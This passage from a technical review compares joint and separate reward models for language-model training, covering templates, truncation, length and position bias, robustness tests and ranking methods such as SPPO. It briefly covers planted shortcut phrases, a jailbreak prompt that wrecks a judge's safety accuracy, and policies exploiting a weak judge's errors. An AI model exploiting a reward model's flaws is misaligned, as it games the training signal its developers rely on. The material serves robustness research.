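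The judges also supplied training pairs in different ways. The joint model compared the eight candidates in a knockout tournament, which gives seven winner-loser pairs. The separate scorer scored every candidate, and the program then sampled eight pairs from the list. This difference in pairs could have affected the summariser even if the judges had been equally accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also report automatic win rates against human-written summaries. The summariser trained with the joint judge won 86.2% or 85.5% of the time, depending on a training detail, and the one trained with the separate scorer won 82.4% or 83.5%. These figures are biased because the joint judge also decided which summaries won, so a summariser that had learned from its preferences would score well whether or not people agreed.

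The newer comparison in *RRC* is less favourable. When Wang and colleagues used their two judges for reinforcement learning, most of the joint judge's lead disappeared on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers. To score a single answer, they had the joint judge compare it with a reference answer from the model in training, and used the probability of the winning label as the reward. They argue that this conversion loses much of what the judge has learned, partly because written reasoning pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. If they are right, a joint model's accuracy on pairs can overstate its value as a source of rewards.

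### Where joint classifiers stand now

Separate scoring is still the default. Lambert calls a Bradley-Terry model with a small linear head the canonical implementation, and several developers prefer separate scoring for reasons other than accuracy. Dong and colleagues' joint model did better on RewardBench, but they used their separate scorer to rank answers for further training because it needs only one pass per answer and a length penalty was easier to subtract from its score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that developers can use single-image scores to set a quality threshold or filter a dataset, while a joint model would need a reference image for this. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), however, recommends pairwise models for comparing or ranking candidates when relative quality matters more than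 an absolute score.

Con-J, a judge that reads both answers and writes out its reasoning, scored 3.2 points higher than Ye and colleagues' joint classifier on creative writing, a significant difference, but only 0.4 points higher on maths and 0.5 on code. It has to generate up to 512 tokens, while the classifier needs a single pass. The written reasons may not be what makes Con-J more accurate, since in a further experiment on maths, a version without them did about as well on ordinary test data.

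A reasoning judge doesn't always beat a good model that scores each answer alone. Ye and colleagues also trained Con-J on a public collection of about 80,000 pairs, and it averaged 86.5% across the four RewardBench categories. Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry baseline, trained on a cleaned version of the same collection, averaged 90.6%. The base models differ (Qwen2 7B for Con-J and Llama 3.1 8B for the baseline), so this comparison can't settle which design is better. Among the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained to reason in 2025, average accuracy was about the same whether the judge read one answer or both, once ties and changes of order were counted fairly.

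## What do the template and the head lead the model to learn?

A reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. If people usually prefer the longer of two answers, a model that only counts tokens will agree with them more often than chance. The template and the head affect which reasons a joint model can learn. Truncation hides part of the text, and the head's initial weights determine how much the verdict draws on the base model's knowledge when training begins. Having both answers in the input also makes it easy for the model to learn to rely on differences between them, such as length, that predict the winner without using the prompt.

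### What truncation hides

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem are identical for 900 tokens and differ only in the last line. With a 300-token prompt, PairRM has room for at most 874 tokens of each, so it receives the same text twice. The network can't learn why the rater chose one over the other, and the example only adds noise to training.

Truncation could also lead the model to favour answers that break off. LLM-Blender's code cuts overlong answers at the length limit, often in mid-sentence. If raters mostly chose longer answers, the cut-off answers would more often be the winners, and the model might learn to score them higher for being cut off. It would then reward a chatbot for stopping halfway through an answer. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by deleting the last few words of short answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

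A developer can test whether truncation removes useful evidence by using pairs of answers that differ mainly near the end. If truncation is the problem, shortening the text the answers share until both endings fit should raise accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the endings may not matter, or the model may never have learned to use them because the same length limit cut them off in training. Only retraining with a higher limit can show which explanation is right.

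### What the head can use from the start

The labels "A" and "B", unlike a new linear head, let a judge use what the base model has already learned about comparing options, but only if the template leads the base model to write one of those letters.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses vision-language models without further training to judge a robot's progress on a task, with the probability of "True" as the score. The models are evaluated on how well their scores follow the order of the video frames, where 1 is perfect. Wrapping the same prompt in a chat template lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's result from 0.947 to 0.269 on one dataset and from 0.946 to 0.703 on another. Molmo2-8B's result fell less, from 0.570 to 0.408 on the first dataset. The weights and the label were the same, so the wrapping caused the drop. Preference training would probably repair much of this in a joint judge, but a judge with only a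 few thousand training records could still perform worse because of the poor starting point.

Renaming the labels after training shows how much a joint judge depends on them. This test replaces "A" and "B" with "X" and "Y" in the template and compares the probabilities of the new letters. If accuracy holds, the model has learned to name the better answer by whatever label the template gives it. If accuracy falls to 50%, training has tied the verdict to the original letters. A second test can measure the advantage that letters get from pretraining. It trains one judge with "A" and "B" and another with arbitrary words such as "lamp" and "river", using 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. If the judge with letters leads but its lead shrinks as the data grow, that would mean pretraining had supplied knowledge the other judge had to learn.

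Swapping the letters separates two kinds of bias. In the usual template the first answer is always A, so a preference for the first place looks the same as a preference for the letter "A". Calling the first answer B and the second A gives two more measurements. Suppose the log-odds that answer *a* is better are:

| Place of *a* | *a* has the letter A | *a* has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.9 |
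| Second | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The average of all four is 0.4, the model's preference for *a* itself. Being first adds 0.65 and being second subtracts 0.65. The letter A adds 0.15 and the letter B subtracts 0.15. Most of the bias in this example therefore comes from position. However, a judge's training data never puts B first, so a large drop in its accuracy could also be due to the unfamiliar layout.

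*reward-lens* applies a reward model's final head to the hidden states of earlier layers to find where in the network a preference appears. In the 32-layer Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the better and worse answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this happened 64% to 78% of the way through, depending on the type of pair. Both models score answers separately, but the same measurement would work on a label-token judge, using the difference between the output vectors for "A" and "B" as the head. Measuring the judge before and after preference training would show how much of the verdict existed before training. It wouldn't show which parts of the network cause the verdict, because in both Skywork and ArmoRM the parts that seemed to contribute most were not the ones that changed the score most when replaced.

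### Judging the answers without the prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) separates two causes of a preference, which are how well each answer serves the prompt and any features of the answers unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary preference data can't always separate them, because both answers in every record are on topic. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of records, a model can reach 80% accuracy by picking the answer with more tokens.

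In the data that Liu and colleagues used, the winning answer was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. A joint model could lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by returning log-odds of 0.41 for the longer answer in every pair. This small gain requires no understanding of either text. Separate scorers can also learn to favour length, since they see the length of each answer they score. But they can't apply one fixed bonus to the longer answer in every pair, because their log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of their log-odds for A over B and for B over C.

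#### Unrelated prompts

The simplest test of whether a model relies on the prompt is to keep the two answers and replace the prompt with one from another record. If neither answer is relevant to the new prompt, a model that does rely on it should return a probability near one half, averaged over both answer orders. If the model still picks the original winner in 70% of pairs, it can reach that rate from the answers alone.

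Liu and colleagues added such pairs to the training data for a joint model based on Gemma 2 9B, which used the [CONTEXT], [RESPONSE A] and [RESPONSE B] template. From each of about 700,000 preference records, they could make 14 new examples by borrowing answers from two other records. In eight of these, an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. In the other six, both answers are off topic and the target is a tie. They ran an ordinary joint model on half of the new examples and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 from the target. Including the originals, this left about 2.4 million training examples. By that count, the ordinary model missed by that much on roughly 35% of the new examples it judged. Most of the misses were probably ties, since an off-topic answer should be easy to recognise next to an on-topic one.

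Training on the larger set raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on hard chat, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. The ties seem to have contributed little. A chat model trained using the judge had a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 of 51.7% when Liu and colleagues left the ties out and 52.5% when they included them, compared with 33.5% for one trained using the ordinary judge.

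In one experiment, researchers deliberately planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of one winning answer in ten. They trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, an ordinary one and one that also used borrowed answers. They then added the phrase to new answers at random and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. A model unaffected by the phrase would pick answers containing it about as often as they occurred. The model trained with borrowed answers came closer to this than the ordinary one.

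A sensible person might prefer a fluent, true answer to a garbled one even when neither is relevant to the prompt, so a tie isn't always the right target for an unrelated prompt. A stronger test uses a prompt that should reverse the verdict. With "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the answers, the prompts could be "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which Australian city hosted the 2000 Olympics?" A model that ignores the prompt gives the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly once. *RMGAP* (2026) uses a language model to write such prompts. Each describes a situation that only one chosen response fits well, without naming the required style.

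For models that score each answer separately, a prompt swap needs another control, because a prompt can raise or lower the score of any answer. *Poolwise* (2026) checks whether a response scores higher with its own prompt than with others, then repeats the check with a fixed reply in place of the response. With the fixed reply, the original prompt gave the highest score 19% to 21% of the time against four random prompts, about the 20% expected by chance. Against three closely related prompts, where chance is 25%, it did so 47% of the time for one Skywork model and 43% for another model, so both scorers respond partly to the prompt alone. In a joint model, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels when the two answer orders are averaged.

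#### Are joint models more prone to this?

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, with and without Liu and colleagues' method. If joint models rely more on features unrelated to the prompt, the method should help them more. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Base model | Joint, plain | Joint, with the method | Separate, plain | Separate, with the method |
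|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 78.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 67.0 |

The separate scorers gained more than the joint model with the two larger base models. The joint model gained far more with the smallest, but its plain version had scored below 50% in three of the four categories, so the first training run may have gone badly. These results don't support the idea that joint input generally makes such shortcuts worse.

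### Changes in wording and format

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the winner unchanged. They tested seven separate scorers and three joint judges that choose between "A" and "B". The table shows the percentage accuracy of one separate scorer and all three joint judges before and after some of the changes. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models are the closest match, as both are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

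| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (separate) | Skywork-Critic 8B (joint) | Skywork-Critic 70B (joint) | Self-taught evaluator 70B (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 90 → 89 | 93 → 92 | 89 → 88 |
| Winning answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 79 | 95 → 81 | 92 → 87 |
| Prompt in code, letters shifted by 13 | 91 → 66 | 92 → 77 | 95 → 86 | 92 → 78 |
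| Prompt in code, letters shifted by 2 | 91 → 60 | 92 → 77 | 95 → 80 | 92 → 67 |
| Formats of the maths answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 95 → 80 | 97 → 83 | 84 → 79 |
| "Bad" written beside the better program and "good" beside the worse | 93 → 22 | 97 → 21 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 63 |
| Each program followed by the other answer's code, which never runs | 93 → 15 | 97 → 62 | 99 → 49 | 98 → 81 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small and large models of both kinds share the weakness. Developers' choices seem to matter at least as much as whether a model reads the two answers together. One jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get a chatbot to break its rules, cut the self-taught evaluator's accuracy on safety pairs from 91% to 8%, while Skywork-Critic 8B's accuracy rose from 91% to 96%.

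The coded prompts come close to a test without a prompt. Language models can often decode a shift of 13 letters because it is common on the internet, but a shift of 2 is rare. Skywork-Critic 8B scored 77% with both, which suggests that it decoded little of either and picked most of the winners from the answers alone. It could have done this without a superficial shortcut, because two answers to the same question reveal a good deal about the question. A joint model can use what the answers have in common, which is unavailable to a model that reads only one answer at a time.

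Swapping the maths formats exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In all its maths pairs, the right solution has its final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading, so a judge can score well by recognising the box. This casts some doubt on the 8.3-point lead on reasoning that Dong and colleagues' joint model had over their separate scorer. It might also explain part of the fall in reasoning that Liu and colleagues saw, if their method made the judge rely less on format. Testing all four models with the formats swapped would settle both questions.

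Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt *reWordBench* from its description and tested joint models based on Gemma 2 9B. The model trained without their method scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the altered pairs. Their method adds answers that a language model has rewritten to be better or worse in one respect, and it trains the reward model to treat two answers as tied when the prompt is unrelated to them. This raised the scores to 85.2% and 67.9%, which still left a large gap of 17.3 points.

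The other studies of format concern models that score answers separately. Wu and colleagues trained a scorer with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of it. On hard chat, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the altered pairs but fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original pairs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that changes to the style of the response did more damage overall than changes to the prompt, though the largest effect on the smallest InternLM2 scorer came from a change to the prompt.

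#### Rewording the template

Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and answers but used each joint judge's own template, so they didn't test what happens when the template changes. One way to test this is to replace [RESPONSE A] and [RESPONSE B] in a trained judge's template with "First answer" and "Second answer", keeping "A" and "B" as the labels. If many verdicts change, the judge was relying on the exact separators to find the answers or to link them to the letters. If retraining with the new separators restores accuracy, the wording itself doesn't matter, and any clear separator would have worked.

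Results from nearby fields suggest the template can have a large effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples in a prompt can shift a language model's accuracy by 30 points. Unlike those models, a joint judge is trained on a fixed template, so it may be more stable in that format and less stable outside it.

The instruction in a template can matter as much as its separators. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five separate scorers on moral judgments. Their accuracy was between 42% and 59% when every item appeared as the response to the same yes-or-no question, and between 69% and 79% when the instruction fitted the task. A low score may therefore be due to the wrong template rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

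An instruction can also change how strict a judge is. *CUARewardBench* (2025) used prompted models to decide whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the judge, a template with stricter criteria made its verdicts of success 9.1 points more reliable and its verdicts of failure 4.4 points less reliable.

### When the code reads the wrong position

RLHFlow's sample code for the Llama 3 judge puts the comparison in a user turn, applies the chat template and compares the logits for "A" and "B" at the last position. It doesn't explicitly request an assistant header, the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. Some tokenizers' templates always add this header, and others add it only when the code sets `add_generation_prompt`. The template stored with the tokenizer therefore determines whether the last position comes after the header or at the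 end of the user turn.

If the template adds the assistant header, the model next predicts the first word of the reply. If it doesn't, the last token is the marker that closes the user's turn. In ordinary chat data, another header follows that marker, so the original Llama 3 would give "A" and "B" tiny probabilities there. Dong and colleagues describe their training as instruction-following with the letter as the label, which would normally put the letter after the assistant header. A judge trained that way has not been trained to give its verdict directly after the closing marker.

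A program that reads the probabilities at the wrong position would still return a plausible number. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.00006 at the closing marker and "B" has 0.00002. Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.75, the same result as if the probabilities had been 0.75 and 0.25. The developer can catch this error by printing the last few tokens of the input and the sum of the two probabilities. After training, the sum should be close to 1 at the right position. A sum near zero means the model gives most of the probability to other tokens there.

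The string must be the same in training and use, up to the position where the label belongs. If training put the letter straight after the closing marker, adding the header would therefore create a mismatch. RLHFlow reports RewardBench accuracies within 0.3 points of those in the paper, so its test setup probably read the right position. A developer who loads the judge with a different copy of the Llama 3 tokenizer could still get another template. The sample code also removes the beginning-of-text token, which is worth checking against the training code.

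Models that score each answer separately can be just as sensitive to the last token. *Poolwise* measured how much higher a response scores with its own prompt than with random ones. Removing the end-of-sequence marker reduced this difference by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of five models, and by 0.57 in the fifth.

### Length

To look for a length bias, Dong and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts. For each prompt, they computed the correlation between the answers' lengths and their scores. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own Llama 3 scorer. The number of answers per prompt is 8 in the paper's text and 16 in the figure caption, but with 2,000 prompts, chance would not explain either average. Both models score answers separately, so joint reading can't explain the difference between them. Dong and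 colleagues suggest that it comes partly from their training data, which included three datasets where the preferred answers were shorter.

Longer answers may contain more useful information, so a positive correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a model is biased. Padding an answer with empty sentences is a cleaner test, because the score should then stay the same or fall.

No comparable correlation seems to have been published for a joint model, though it is simple to compute. With eight answers to a prompt, compare every pair in both orders, which takes 56 passes, and average the log-odds for each pair. Then give each answer the mean of its log-odds against the other seven:

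m(a) = [sum of q(a,b) over the other seven answers b] / 7.

The correlation of m with length is directly comparable with Dong and colleagues' figures. For a separate scorer, q(a,b) is r(a) − r(b), so m(a) is 8/7 times the difference between r(a) and the average score of all eight answers. Subtracting a constant and multiplying by a positive number don't change a correlation, so m and r have the same correlation with length.

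The closest evidence on joint models comes from Liu and colleagues. When their ordinary joint judge picked the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 3,072 characters, compared with 1,770 for the judge trained with borrowed answers. The ordinary judge can't have chosen on length alone, because its choices from 64 answers were slightly shorter, at 2,992 characters, whereas the longest of 64 answers would usually be longer than the longest of eight. The longer choices didn't win more often. In the best-of-eight test, they beat GPT-4's answers 50.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the shorter ones.

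## How are pairwise verdicts turned into rankings and training signals?

A joint model compares two answers at a time, but developers often have eight or more candidates for one prompt. They may want the best candidate, a full ranking, or a number for each answer that a training algorithm can use. If they had a separate score for each answer, they would only have to sort the scores. With pairwise verdicts, they have to decide which pairs to compare and how to combine the results, and these decisions can change which answer wins.

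### Four ways to combine verdicts

Jiang and colleagues offer two rules that use every pair in both orders, which takes N(N − 1) calls to the model for N answers. MaxLogits adds up an answer's log-odds against all the others. If f(i,j) is the output when answer i comes first, with the prompt left out, then

MaxLogits(i) = sum over the other answers j of [f(i,j) − f(j,i)].

Each term is twice q(i,j), the preference that remains after averaging the two orders. MaxWins instead gives an answer one point for each comparison it wins, counting the two orders separately. If swapping the answers changes which one wins, each gets one point.

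MaxLogits accounts for the strength of each preference, so one overconfident verdict can distort the ranking. An answer that wins one comparison by 6 and loses six others by 0.9 has a positive total, although it beat only one of seven answers. MaxWins would rank it near the bottom. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues got the best results with MaxLogits and made it the default.

An alternative that uses less compute is a single pass, like one sweep of bubble sort. The program shuffles the answers, takes the first as the current best, compares it with the next, keeps the winner, and continues to the end of the list.

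A knockout tournament also needs only N − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates an answer. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs neighbouring answers, advances the one with the higher score, and moves an unpaired answer straight to the next round. In its published algorithm, the second answer advances if the scores are equal, so frequent ties would favour answers in that position.

The table gives the number of calls for eight answers. Calls within a step can run in parallel, so the last column gives the number of steps that must run in sequence.

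| Method | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix (MaxLogits or MaxWins) | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| Single pass | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Separate scores | 8 | not needed | 1 |

Joint calls are also longer, because each one includes both answers. With a 300-token prompt and eight answers of 400 tokens each, a separate scorer processes 5,600 tokens. A knockout tournament that judges each pair in both orders processes 15,400, and the full matrix 61,600, unless the program can reuse some computations.

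The methods that use fewer comparisons are more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the best answer wins each comparison with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In a knockout of eight, it has to win three times, so it finishes first with probability 0.73. In a single pass, it needs seven wins if it starts first and only one if it starts last, and its probability of finishing first, averaged over all starting places, is 0.65. The knockout is therefore the better choice here for the same number of calls. In the full matrix, the best answer can lose one comparison and still rank first.

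Theoretical guarantees for knockout tournaments depend on the preferences being orderly. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes a version that repeats noisy comparisons and finds a nearly best option with high probability. One of its assumptions is *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if *a* usually beats *b* and *b* usually beats *c*, then *a* beats *c* at least as often as *a* beats *b* and at least as often as *b* beats *c*. Preferences violate this assumption if they form a cycle in which *a* usually beats *b*, *b* usually beats *c*, and *c* usually beats *a*.

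### When verdicts form a cycle

Suppose a joint model, after averaging both orders, gives these log-odds:

- *a* beats *b* by 0.8
- *b* beats *c* by 0.6
- *c* beats *a* by 0.4

MaxWins produces a three-way tie, because each answer beats one other. For MaxLogits, the sums of q are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for *a*, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for *b* and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for *c*, so *a* wins. (The formula above doubles all three sums, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

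The result of a single pass depends on the shuffle:

| Starting order | First comparison | Second comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* beats *b* | *c* beats *a* | *c* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* beats *c* | *a* beats *b* | *a* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *c* beats *a* | *b* beats *c* | *b* |

The last answer always wins because it is compared only with the answer it can beat. A knockout has the same problem because, with three answers, the one that skips the first round wins.

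Bradley-Terry scores can't produce such a cycle, because the differences between them add up to zero around any loop, whereas the log-odds in the example add up to 1.8.

MaxLogits resolves the cycle by turning the verdicts back into separate scores. Dividing the sums of q by 3 gives about 0.13 for *a* and −0.07 for *b* and *c*, which fit the three log-odds with the smallest squared error. These scores predict gaps of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, leaving 0.6 of the log-odds unexplained in each comparison. This remainder is a purely circular preference, and MaxLogits discards it. The final ranking therefore still benefits from the model reading answers side by side, but it cannot represent cycles.

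Discarding the circular part can lose useful information, depending on where that part comes from. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items on each of four topics: the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. They found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than random noise around one ranking could explain, even when they held the prompt's wording and the order of the items fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

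For jokes, such a mixture might reflect real differences in taste. But city populations have only one correct order, so a cycle in those comparisons must contain an error. The results can't show how often joint reward models produce cycles, because the models tested were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and violating strong stochastic transitivity doesn't always produce a cycle.

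A developer can count cycles without any extra calls once the full matrix is available. If w(i) is the number of answers that i beats, and there are no ties, the number of circular triples among eight answers is

56 − sum of w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2.

A consistent ranking gives zero, and random verdicts give 14 on average.

### A model that allows cycles at the cost of separate scoring

The vector model that Zhang and colleagues built to reverse its verdict exactly when the answers swap places is called the General Preference Model, and dates from October 2024. It rescales each answer's vector to length 1. The vector's entries come in pairs, and a second small component uses the prompt alone to give each pair a non-negative weight. If the l-th pair is (a_l, a′_l) for one answer and (b_l, b′_l) for the other, the log-odds are

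f(x,a,b) = sum over l of λ_l(x) · (a_l·b′_l − a′_l·b_l),

where λ_l(x) is the weight of that pair. With just one pair of entries, each answer is an arrow on a circle, and the formula equals λ times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *a* to *b*. An answer beats every other answer less than half a turn ahead of it. If all the arrows lie within half the circle, they form a ranking. If they spread around the circle, they can form a cycle. The example above fits exactly, with turns of about 75.5° from *a* to *b*, 133.4° from *b* to *c* and 151.0° from *c* back to *a*, and a weight of about 0.83.

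Vectors with more pairs of entries can represent more complicated patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k entries are enough to represent any table of log-odds among k answers, provided that swapping two answers reverses the sign of their log-odds. Ranking eight answers takes eight passes through the language model, followed by 28 vector calculations that need almost no compute.

To test cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In one dataset, the more honest answer beats the more truthful one, which beats the more helpful one, which beats the more honest one. With Gemma 2B as the base, their model was 100% accurate on all four. A Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

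Any ranking of three answers gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so a Bradley-Terry model can reach at most about 67% accuracy if the test covers the three equally. Zhang and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in likening its results to random guessing. The test used artificial cycles and new pairings of answers from the training data. It shows that their model can learn cycles, but not that human preferences contain many of them.

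The model's higher scores on RewardBench don't settle that question either. RewardBench tests one pair at a time, and separate scores for the two answers can always represent the verdict on a single pair. The gain probably comes from something else, such as easier training or a more flexible head.

### Choosing samples and labelling pairs

The simplest use of a ranking is best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the judge picks one. Only the winner matters, so a knockout tournament is enough. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used one, with judges that write out their reasoning, to choose among solutions to maths problems. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose over the elimination rounds.

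Rankings can also supply training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of winning and losing answers. DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measuring both against a frozen reference model. If π is the model in training and π₀ the reference, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(β · [log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))]),

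where β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference.

Dong and colleagues repeated this process three times with 20,000 new prompts each time. They sampled answers at two levels of randomness, ranked them, and used the best and the worst of eight as a training pair. Their final model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. (Length control is a statistical adjustment for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.)

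For the ranking, they chose their separate scorer over their joint model. They said it needed less compute and was about as accurate except on reasoning. It also made length easy to penalise, which mattered because early experiments had shown a strong length bias.

A developer who needs only the best and the worst answer doesn't have to compare every pair, which weakens the objection that pairwise judging takes too many calls. A knockout tournament among eight answers finds the best in seven comparisons. If the verdicts are consistent, the worst answer is one of the four that lost in the first round, and three more comparisons will find it. That makes 10 calls if the model reads each pair in one order, or 20 if it reads both orders, compared with 8 to score each answer separately.

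The length penalty doesn't rule out a joint model either. Subtracting λ times the length from each separate score changes the log-odds by −λ(length of a − length of b), and a developer can make the same adjustment to a joint model's output. The similar accuracy is a more persuasive reason to use separate scores for chat, but a developer training a model for maths or code might have chosen differently. Dong and colleagues left a fuller comparison for later work. They also mention a Mistral model that Hoang Tran trained with repeated DPO on PairRM's verdicts. It reached 26.4% on the same benchmark, so a small joint model can supply useful labels.

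### Win probability as a reward

Labelling only a winner and a loser discards how strongly the judge preferred one to the other. Munos and colleagues use the win probability itself. They describe training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to maximise the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The goal is

π* = the model π that maximises its lowest win probability against any opponent π′.

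The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time on average. If one answer beats all the others, the model always writes that answer. If the answers form a cycle, it has to mix them. In the example above, it writes *a* about 33.5% of the time, *b* 22.7% and *c* 43.7%. It writes *c* most often because *c* is the only answer that beats *a*, even though MaxLogits ranks *c* joint last.

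Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers can serve a divided population better. In their example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle. A model that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward writes only one answer, and a tiny change in the size of one group makes it switch to another. At the equilibrium, the probability of each answer stays close to one third. But if the cycle comes from a judge's errors on a factual question, mixing would train the model to give wrong answers some of the time.

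#### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, compares an answer from the current model with one from a blend of the current and original models. The reward for the current model's answer y against the other answer y′ is

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where μ is the original model and τ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Subtracting 1/2 makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. Each sampled answer needs only one comparison, or two calls in both orders.

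Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries, with PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator. The version closest to pure self-play, with a blend weight of 0.125 on the original model, beat an ordinary RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9%, and a model trained only against the original won 14.8%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because the methods used different judges and the team did not tune each method's settings.

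#### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, estimate each answer's win probability from a larger sample. Their method, SPPO, has three steps in each round:

1. The current model writes K answers to a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair, and each answer gets its average win probability, W.
3. Training changes the probability of each answer according to W.

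The loss for an answer y is

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(W(y) − 1/2)]²,

where π_t is the model at the start of the round and η sets the size of the change. An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability. In the cycle example, counting an answer's comparison with itself as 1/2, W is 0.530 for *a*, 0.485 for *b* and 0.484 for *c*. With η = 10, the target is to multiply their probabilities by 1.36, 0.86 and 0.86.

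This loss gives the winning and losing answers separate targets. DPO only trains the gap between their log-probabilities to grow, so the winning answer can become less likely as long as the losing answer's log-probability falls faster.

In the example, the first round favours *a*. As *a* becomes more common, *c* wins more often and starts to gain, so the model may keep moving around the cycle. Wu and colleagues prove that, if training fits every target exactly, the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. This doesn't guarantee that the final model is close to the equilibrium. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest model converges, but to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. Their proof applies only to a simplified model that stores a probability for every possible answer.

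With PairRM as the judge and 60,000 prompts, SPPO brought Mistral-7B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 38.77%. The number of calls needed to compare every pair among K answers grows with K². With eight answers to each of 60,000 prompts, judging every pair in both orders would take about 3.4 million calls.

#### Why position bias matters here

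These methods assume that the two players' win probabilities add up to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states this condition for all pairs at once by requiring that the table of win probabilities plus its transpose equal 1 in every entry. A joint model that runs in only one order can break this condition. If its bias adds 0.8 to the first answer's log-odds and the program always puts the answer being scored first, an average answer gets a win probability of about 0.69. SPPO would then train the policy to make nearly every sampled answer more likely. Averaging the model's outputs over both orders restores the condition.

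*S-SPPO* (2026) applies a semantic calibration to SPPO's win rates and proves that the calibrated game still has a constant sum and that the average model still converges at the 1/√T rate.

After several rounds of SPPO, the language model may write answers unlike any the judge was trained on. A judge as small as PairRM may misjudge these answers, and the language model could learn to exploit its errors. To address this, *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, as Nash-MD does.

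A win probability can also be a poor reward for training a judge. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) trained a model to score images and rewarded it with the average win probability implied by its own scores. Because a wider gap between scores always increased the reward, the scores drifted towards the extremes. The paper replaced this reward with one that stops increasing once the gap exceeds a fixed margin.

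#### Do better preference models train better language models?

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model as the judge in SPPO and in a variant called GPO, which uses average log-odds instead of the average win probability. GPO's signal is therefore a scaled version of MaxLogits, while SPPO's is a softer version of MaxWins. The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds. In each cell, the first figure is for a Bradley-Terry judge and the second is for the General Preference Model.

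| Judge size and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 20% |
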